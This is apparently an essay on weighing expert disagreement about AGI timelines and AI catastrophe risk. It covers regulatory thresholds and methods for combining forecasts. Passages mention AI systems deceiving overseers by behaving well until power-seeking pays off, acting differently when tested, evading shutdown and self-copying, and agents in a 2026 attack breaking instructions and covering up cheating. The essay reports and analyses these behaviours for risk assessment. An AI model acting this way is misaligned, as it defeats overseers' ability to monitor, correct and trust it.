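Andrew Ng, a machine learning researcher who was then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, said in 2015 that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. No one has settled on Mars, so we don't know what problems a settlement would have. Stuart Russell answered that AI research is more like planning to move the human race to Mars without considering what people will breathe there.

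Russell's reply works if the trip is under way and the travellers know they will need air. Ng's comparison is more convincing for designs that nobody has invented yet. Someone working on the safety of neural networks in 1985 would have had little idea what language models would be like, and might have achieved little.

In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, which would give people time to find and fix problems. They also argue that a system would have to prove itself in minor roles before anyone trusted it with important ones, so one that misread instructions disastrously would fail early. In a 2024 essay, they argued that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, because there are no similar past events to count and no tested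 theory to calculate from.

They are right that a figure like 10.5% isn't a measurement. Every number in the table could be badly wrong, and the decimal place makes the total look more precise than it is. The sum is more useful for showing which assumptions matter. Someone who ignores unknown designs, for instance, is in effect assuming either that they won't be built or that they wouldn't be dangerous.

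The argument about minor roles is convincing for incompetent systems but less so for deceptive ones. Carlsmith points out that a system with long-term aims might have good reason to behave well long after people start using it, until seeking power is worth the risk. That possibility also depends on design, since a service that handles one request and keeps nothing afterwards would have no reason to wait.

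Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend measures that help under many assumptions and whichever design succeeds, such as better defences against hacking and closer monitoring of how people use AI. These measures would probably not be enough against a system far more capable than the people defending against it, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such a system will be built.

Paul Christiano's 2016 essay "Prosaic AI Alignment" makes the best-known case for starting early. By prosaic AGI he meant AGI that people build without discovering anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works, for example by training much larger neural networks with known methods. He argued that this was plausible, though not certain, and that researchers could begin work on aligning such AGI at once because they already had the methods and could run experiments. It might also arrive sooner than AGI that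 needed new ideas, which would leave less time to prepare.

His argument also accounts for how much research can reduce the risk from each design, which the sum over designs leaves out. Suppose a year of research could cut the risk of design A from 5% to 3%. That would reduce the total risk by 1.2 percentage points (60% of 2). If the same effort on design C could only cut its risk from 30% to 29%, the total would fall by 0.1 points. The two designs contribute equally to the total risk, but work on A, the familiar design, would reduce it twelve times as much.

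Christiano's bet looks good so far. The leading systems of 2026 are large neural networks trained by prediction and reinforcement learning, and safety researchers can study them directly. Whether the bet fully succeeds depends on whether such systems reach human level. If Byrnes is right, a lot of the work on language models won't apply to what replaces them, though some of it may, such as methods for finding out what a network has learned. Ng's objection has lost most of its force against work on current systems, which millions of people use, though it still has force against detailed plans for machines that nobody can describe.

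### Rules that assume a path

Lawmakers face the same problem, because they have to specify which systems a rule covers. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties, such as testing models and reporting serious incidents, on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

That threshold makes sense if dangerous ability comes from very large training runs, as it has with language models, but it fits other paths badly. A brain-like system that performed 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly the speed Byrnes has in mind, would need about 10²³ operations to accumulate thirty years of experience, which is a hundredth of the European threshold.

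A fixed threshold on training computation becomes outdated even if developers keep using current methods. If algorithmic efficiency keeps tripling every year, training that takes 10²⁵ operations today will take about an eightieth as many in four years. The threshold also leaves out the computation models use when answering, which they increasingly rely on to improve their answers.

The Act allows for some of this. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold because of its abilities or its number of users, and a company above the threshold can argue that its model doesn't pose such a risk. A computing threshold is also practical because a company can calculate the amount of computing before training begins, when there is no model to test.

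Capability thresholds instead depend on what a system can do. One threshold in OpenAI's 2025 safety framework, for example, is whether a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological weapons. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments should revise plans that assume long timelines if AI systems can complete multiweek software projects by themselves, or if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. Such thresholds apply equally to a language model, a brain-like system or a collection of services.

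They still assume that someone can measure the ability in time. A poor test harness can hide what a model can do. OpenAI's score on a puzzle game, for example, tripled after a change of settings. A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) treats this kind of awareness, in which a model knows that it is an AI and whether it is in training or in use, as one of the preconditions for danger. Developers can also test only what they have already trained, so a design that improves very quickly could pass several thresholds between tests.

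Capability tests also work only if somebody runs them. Most of the companies that have adopted frameworks for such tests have huge data centres, so computing thresholds already cover them. A small team that built Byrnes's machine on a few graphics cards would stay far below the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and regulators might not know there was anything to test.

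## How should a non-expert weigh experts who disagree?

Someone who can't judge AI research has to decide how far to trust the people who can. Philosophers call this the novice/expert problem. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) lists five kinds of evidence a novice might use: the arguments each expert gives, agreement from other experts, appraisals of the experts (including formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

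### Arguments and credentials

Goldman calls the statements in an expert's argument that only specialists can check "esoteric". Many of the important claims about AGI are esoteric, but a novice can check more than one might expect. For example, van Rooij and colleagues' proof that learning human-like behaviour is intractable uses difficult mathematics, but a novice can follow Guerzhoy's reply that the same reasoning would rule out software that recognises photographs, and knows that such software exists.

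A novice who can't follow the content can still watch how a debate goes. If one expert answers every objection and her opponent leaves the main ones unanswered, Goldman takes this as a sign, though not a conclusive one, that she knows more. The outcome was even clearer when Armstrong and Sotala accepted AI Impacts' correction in their dispute. Most disputes about AGI don't end like that. Yudkowsky and Karnofsky each answered the other, and neither conceded. Silence is hard to interpret too. Karnofsky considers the possibility that people with devastating counterarguments find the subject too silly to engage with. Goldman also warns that quick, smooth answers may only show practice at debating, which matters for a subject that people often discuss on podcasts.

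Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement, since a degree or a prize records other experts' approval. Credentials are most informative when the chain of approval starts with people who have repeatedly been right in ways that outsiders could check, and who then trained others. AGI forecasting has no such people. Geoffrey Hinton's Nobel Prize is excellent evidence that he understands neural networks. But Garton Ash (2026) writes in *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?* that Hinton says he puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 50% only because he has no idea how to calculate it. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* criticises journalists for assuming that the people who make the technology must know best about its dangers. Those people probably do know best what the next model will be able to do, but whether it will kill anyone also depends on governments, armies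 and criminals, which AI researchers don't study.

### When agreement adds nothing

Goldman shows that counting the experts on each side can fail completely as a way to choose between them. His example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Even if the guru is usually right, the agreement of a thousand followers adds no evidence beyond his own opinion.

The reasoning uses a ratio. Let H be the claim that AGI is near. The value of one expert's belief in H is

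P(she believes H, if H is true) ÷ P(she believes H, if H is false).

Suppose this ratio is 2 and the novice starts at even odds. After hearing the first expert, the novice should think H has a 67% chance of being true. If a second expert agrees, the novice multiplies the odds by another ratio, which measures how much likelier he is to agree with her when she is right than when she is wrong. If he reached his view separately and is just as reliable, that ratio is also 2, and the probability rises to 80%. If he is equally likely to agree whether she is right or wrong, the ratio is 1, and the probability stays at 67%. This holds even if he agrees with her only 40% of the time.

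Most real cases lie in between. If he agrees with her 90% of the time when she is right and 75% of the time when she is wrong, the ratio is 1.2, and the probability rises only to 71%.

In November 2026, many people moved their predicted dates for AGI earlier, and thezvi describes them as responding to METR's report on progress at Anthropic. A novice who counts each revision as separate evidence counts the same report many times. The revisions still add some evidence if the people who made them would have noticed a serious flaw in the report. Goldman allows for this by treating an expert who looks for objections to a colleague's reasons, and finds answers to them, as partly independent of the colleague.

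Shared social circles create the same problem less obviously. Kokotajlo, Christiano, Amodei and Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who later worked at Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute, all once worked at OpenAI. They have read much of the same work and argued with many of the same people, so they could easily share a mistaken assumption that none of them questions. So could sceptics who trained in the same departments and cite the same critics.

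But people in the same circle don't always agree. In a June 2026 interview with Reed for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Irving said that he and Amodei had discussed a disagreement in 2018 or 2019. Amodei expected a model trained on good behaviour to keep behaving well as it grew, and Irving was much less confident of this. They still disagree. When people who have argued for years agree on something, that is stronger evidence than agreement among people who never argue, though weaker than agreement among strangers.

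### Interests and track records

Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may have sponsored studies of more promising drugs, but a gap that large is a good reason to check who funded a study.

This kind of evidence helps most when only one side has a motive, but in the AGI debate almost everyone has one. Critics can say that a company calls its technology safe to win customers, or calls it dangerous to advertise how powerful its models are. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* describes another version, in which the company warns of danger because it wants an excuse to slow its enormous spending. Since critics can accuse the company of a motive whatever it says, the accusation can't help a novice decide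 whether a particular statement is true.

Statements that go against the speaker's interest are more useful. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about AI's dangers. Paul Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, yet in lectures reproduced in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) he calls for slowing AI development now. Their behaviour is good evidence that they are sincere, but much weaker evidence that they are right.

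Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence, because anybody may later be able to check a claim that only experts can judge today. Few people could have said in 2001 whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone standing there on that day will know. A correct prediction is also more impressive when there were many possible answers. A forecaster who predicts a test score to within two points has shown more skill than one who correctly predicts only that it will rise. AGI hasn't been built yet, so nobody can check which forecast of its arrival is right, and the Persuasion Tournament found almost no link between short-range accuracy and views about long-run risk. A novice therefore has good reason to discount someone who has repeatedly misjudged next year's systems, but can't rely on track records to choose a forecaster and simply adopt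 their date for AGI.

### Combining two forecasts

A novice who can't choose between two experts can combine their forecasts. If one gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving by some date and the other gives it 60%, the simple average is 32.5%.

Another method is to average the odds. A 5% chance is odds of 5 to 95, or 0.0526, and a 60% chance is odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. The geometric mean of the two is

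√(0.0526 × 1.5) = 0.281,

which converts back to a probability of 0.281 ÷ 1.281, or about 22%.

The plain average is right for a novice who thinks one of the experts has the correct probability and each is equally likely to be the one. Half of 5% plus half of 60% is 32.5%. The geometric mean of the odds makes more sense if both experts have roughly the same evidence and each misjudges its strength somewhat. Evidence multiplies odds, and 22% is the midpoint on that scale because the evidence needed to move someone from 5% to 22% would also move her from 22% to 60%.

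The methods also differ in how they handle new evidence. Suppose both experts learn something that is four times as likely if AGI is coming by the date as if it isn't. Their forecasts rise to 17% and 86%. The geometric mean of the new odds gives 53%, and so does updating the old combined forecast of 22% directly. The plain average of the new forecasts is 52%, but updating the old average of 32.5% gives 66%. These two results differ because the evidence also favours the expert who said 60%, so a novice who thinks only one of the experts is right should now trust that one more instead of continuing to trust them equally.

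Very low forecasts affect the geometric mean of the odds much more than the plain average. If the sceptic says 0.1% instead of 5%, the plain average falls only from 32.5% to 30%, while the geometric mean falls from 22% to below 4%. That is reasonable if she can tell a one-in-a-thousand chance from a one-in-twenty chance. But if she just means "very unlikely", the combined forecast depends mostly on a number she didn't intend to be precise.

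Any average will be too cautious if the experts have separate evidence. Suppose two people start at 50%, each sees evidence the other hasn't, and each ends up at 70%. Their combined evidence justifies about 84%, which is higher than either forecast. This upward adjustment depends on the evidence being independent, so it shouldn't be applied to two experts who have read the same METR report.

Combining experts' forecasts makes sense only if the forecasts are about the same event. One person could consistently give a 5% chance that by 2035 machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people, and a 60% chance that by then they will do the work of most professions as well as a typical worker. Averaging those two numbers wouldn't give the probability of either event.

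Forecasts of catastrophe are particularly easy to mix up. Hinton, Irving and Christiano have all given figures of about 50%. Hinton uses his to express ignorance about human extinction. Irving's is the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI. Christiano's is the chance of an AI takeover if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can, which he hopes they won't. To compare his figure with Irving's, a novice would need to know how likely companies are to build it that way, how likely a takeover is if they don't, and how likely a takeover is to kill everyone. If these chances were 40%, 20% and 50%, which are invented numbers, the overall chance of a takeover would be 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 20%, or 32%. The chance that a takeover happens and kills everyone would be half that, or 16%. Two experts who both say 50% could therefore put the chance of everyone dying at 50% and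 16%.

### What two months of argument changed

Experts might disagree only because they haven't listened to each other for long enough. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in 2023 and published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It recruited 22 people, half concerned about AI and half sceptical. The concerned participants were all specialists in relevant fields, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. For about two months they read background material, discussed it and tried to find out why they disagreed.

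The discussion hardly changed either group's forecasts. The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The institute had chosen people who disagreed strongly, so the gap is wider than it would be between typical experts. But the discussion was far longer than any a non-expert is likely to hear, and the institute found little sign that the participants had misunderstood one another.

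The groups also looked for "cruxes", questions that events would settle by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, close about 5% of the gap between the groups, or one percentage point out of roughly 20.

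Both groups gave a chance of around 90% that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant work by 2100, so their disagreement wasn't mainly about whether powerful AI is feasible. They were also fairly close on the chance that AI would do severe harm over the next thousand years, such as extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing, with the sceptics at 30% and the concerned group at 40%. Much of the gap was therefore about how soon the harm would come and which starting assumptions to use. Sceptics gave more weight to how rarely the world changes abruptly, and the concerned group gave more to the danger of creating something more capable than people.

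Reactions to the Hugging Face attack of July 2026 suggest that new evidence does little to narrow the disagreement because each side can fit it into what it already believed. Christiano thinks the attack followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover, though the agents didn't treat people as obstacles or aim for complete control. Breakthrough Journal, whose writers disclaim any special knowledge of AI, accepts that the agents broke instructions and covered up cheating but sees little evidence that they acted of their own volition.

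The plain average of the study's two final medians is about 10%, while the geometric mean of their odds is 1.7%. A novice's preference between the two depends mostly on whether she believes anyone can distinguish 0.12% from, say, 2%.

### Acting before the experts agree

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can weigh experts who disagree about the risk of AI catastrophe. Astronomers can count past asteroid impacts and calculate orbits, but forecasters of AI catastrophe have only personal judgement. A good forecasting record does little to support that judgement when the event is rare. If an event's real chance is 0.1%, a forecaster who says 0.1% can expect a Brier score (a measure of forecast error) of about 0.0010, and one who says 1% can expect about 0.0011. The difference is so small that detecting the tenfold error would take a huge number of similar questions.

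Narayanan and Kapoor also object on principle to basing policy on such estimates, because a government that restricts what people do owes them reasons they can reasonably accept. This is a strong argument against using someone's estimate of 20% to justify an onerous ban, but it applies equally to using someone's estimate of 0.12% to justify doing nothing. They could answer that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants the restriction.

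Karnofsky gives three reasons for not waiting until experts agree. The first is that time is short. He imagines a world where emissions had only recently begun to rise and no climate science existed, and where waiting decades for the science before acting would be a very bad idea. The second is that publicity attracts critics, which he bases partly on experience. When he and his colleagues first talked to AI researchers and economists, their own arguments were too vague to refute, so they had to write detailed reports before they could get useful criticism. The third is that people who always wait for agreement will always act late. He recalls people telling GiveWell, the charity evaluator where he used to work, that insisting on randomised trials could rule out some of the best opportunities.

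The argument from time is the most persuasive of the three. The need for criticism is a reason to publish and fund research, but not to restrict AI. The warning about being late covers only the cases where an alarming idea turns out to be true. Someone who acts on every alarming idea will also act on many false alarms, so it matters how burdensome each action is.

A non-expert can often use a precaution's cost to decide whether to take it, without deciding which expert is right. Suppose one expert gives a 5% chance that AGI arrives by a certain date and another gives 60%, and a precaution would prevent 100 units of damage if it does and would be useless otherwise. If the precaution costs 2 units, it is worth taking at either probability, so both experts should support it. If it costs 50, only the second expert should. The method of combining their forecasts matters only for a narrow range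 of costs. At a cost of 30, for example, the precaution is worth taking if the combined forecast is 32.5% but not if it is 22%. This may be why Kokotajlo and the economist Ege Erdil could agree that society needs a plan, as Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, even though they put the chance that AI would surpass every human expert before 2029 at over 50% and about 20%, respectively.

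Sarma and colleagues give similar advice to governments. They want officials to plan for the early arrival of AGI without first agreeing on how likely it is, as military planners do for a crisis over Taiwan. They would also base each policy on its own evidence, such as AI systems' capabilities for safety rules and job losses for worker assistance. Their report was largely machine-drafted, so its survey figures are worth checking against the original surveys, but the planning advice doesn't depend on those figures.

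Their advice does depend on triggers, observable events that would make governments reconsider, and their two examples may be closer than they look. One is AI completing software projects of several weeks by itself. If METR's time horizons have kept doubling every four months from 16 hours in March 2026, they will reach 80 hours, or two working weeks, around the end of the year. But those horizons are for a 50% success rate, and Sarma and colleagues don't say what rate would count. The other trigger is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Anthropic's own figure for August was 26%, but it includes work that Claude "led" under human supervision, which isn't the same as "substantially automated" work. A company and a regulator could easily disagree about whether this trigger had been met, so someone would have to decide in advance how to measure it and who would do the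 measuring.

Irving (2026) argues in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* that several basic disputes about AI safety will stay open until it is too late to change course, and that AI development should be paused now. He told Reed that every experiment so far has used models that are below human level in important ways, and that he expects their behaviour to change when they become more capable than their supervisors. At DeepMind he worked on a model that had learned to avoid racist answers to factual questions. When the team also trained it to write poetry, it wrote racist poems. Developers can notice and correct a failure like that, but they may not get a second attempt with a system that can resist correction.

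The poetry example supports Irving's worry that good behaviour may not carry over to a new situation, but it comes from a much weaker model of about 2022, and he accepts that better models may generalise better. It doesn't support the 50% figure, which he doesn't claim is precise. His argument also makes a pause hard to end, because if experiments on weaker systems can't settle the question, it is unclear what researchers would have to show before development could resume. Irving proposes using mathematical models and small experiments that imitate the relation between a supervisor and something cleverer, though nobody yet knows how well these will work.

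Even if Irving is right only about the timing, triggers have to go off well before the danger they are meant to detect. A treaty that takes three years to negotiate will come too late if the event that prompts the negotiations happens one year before superintelligence.
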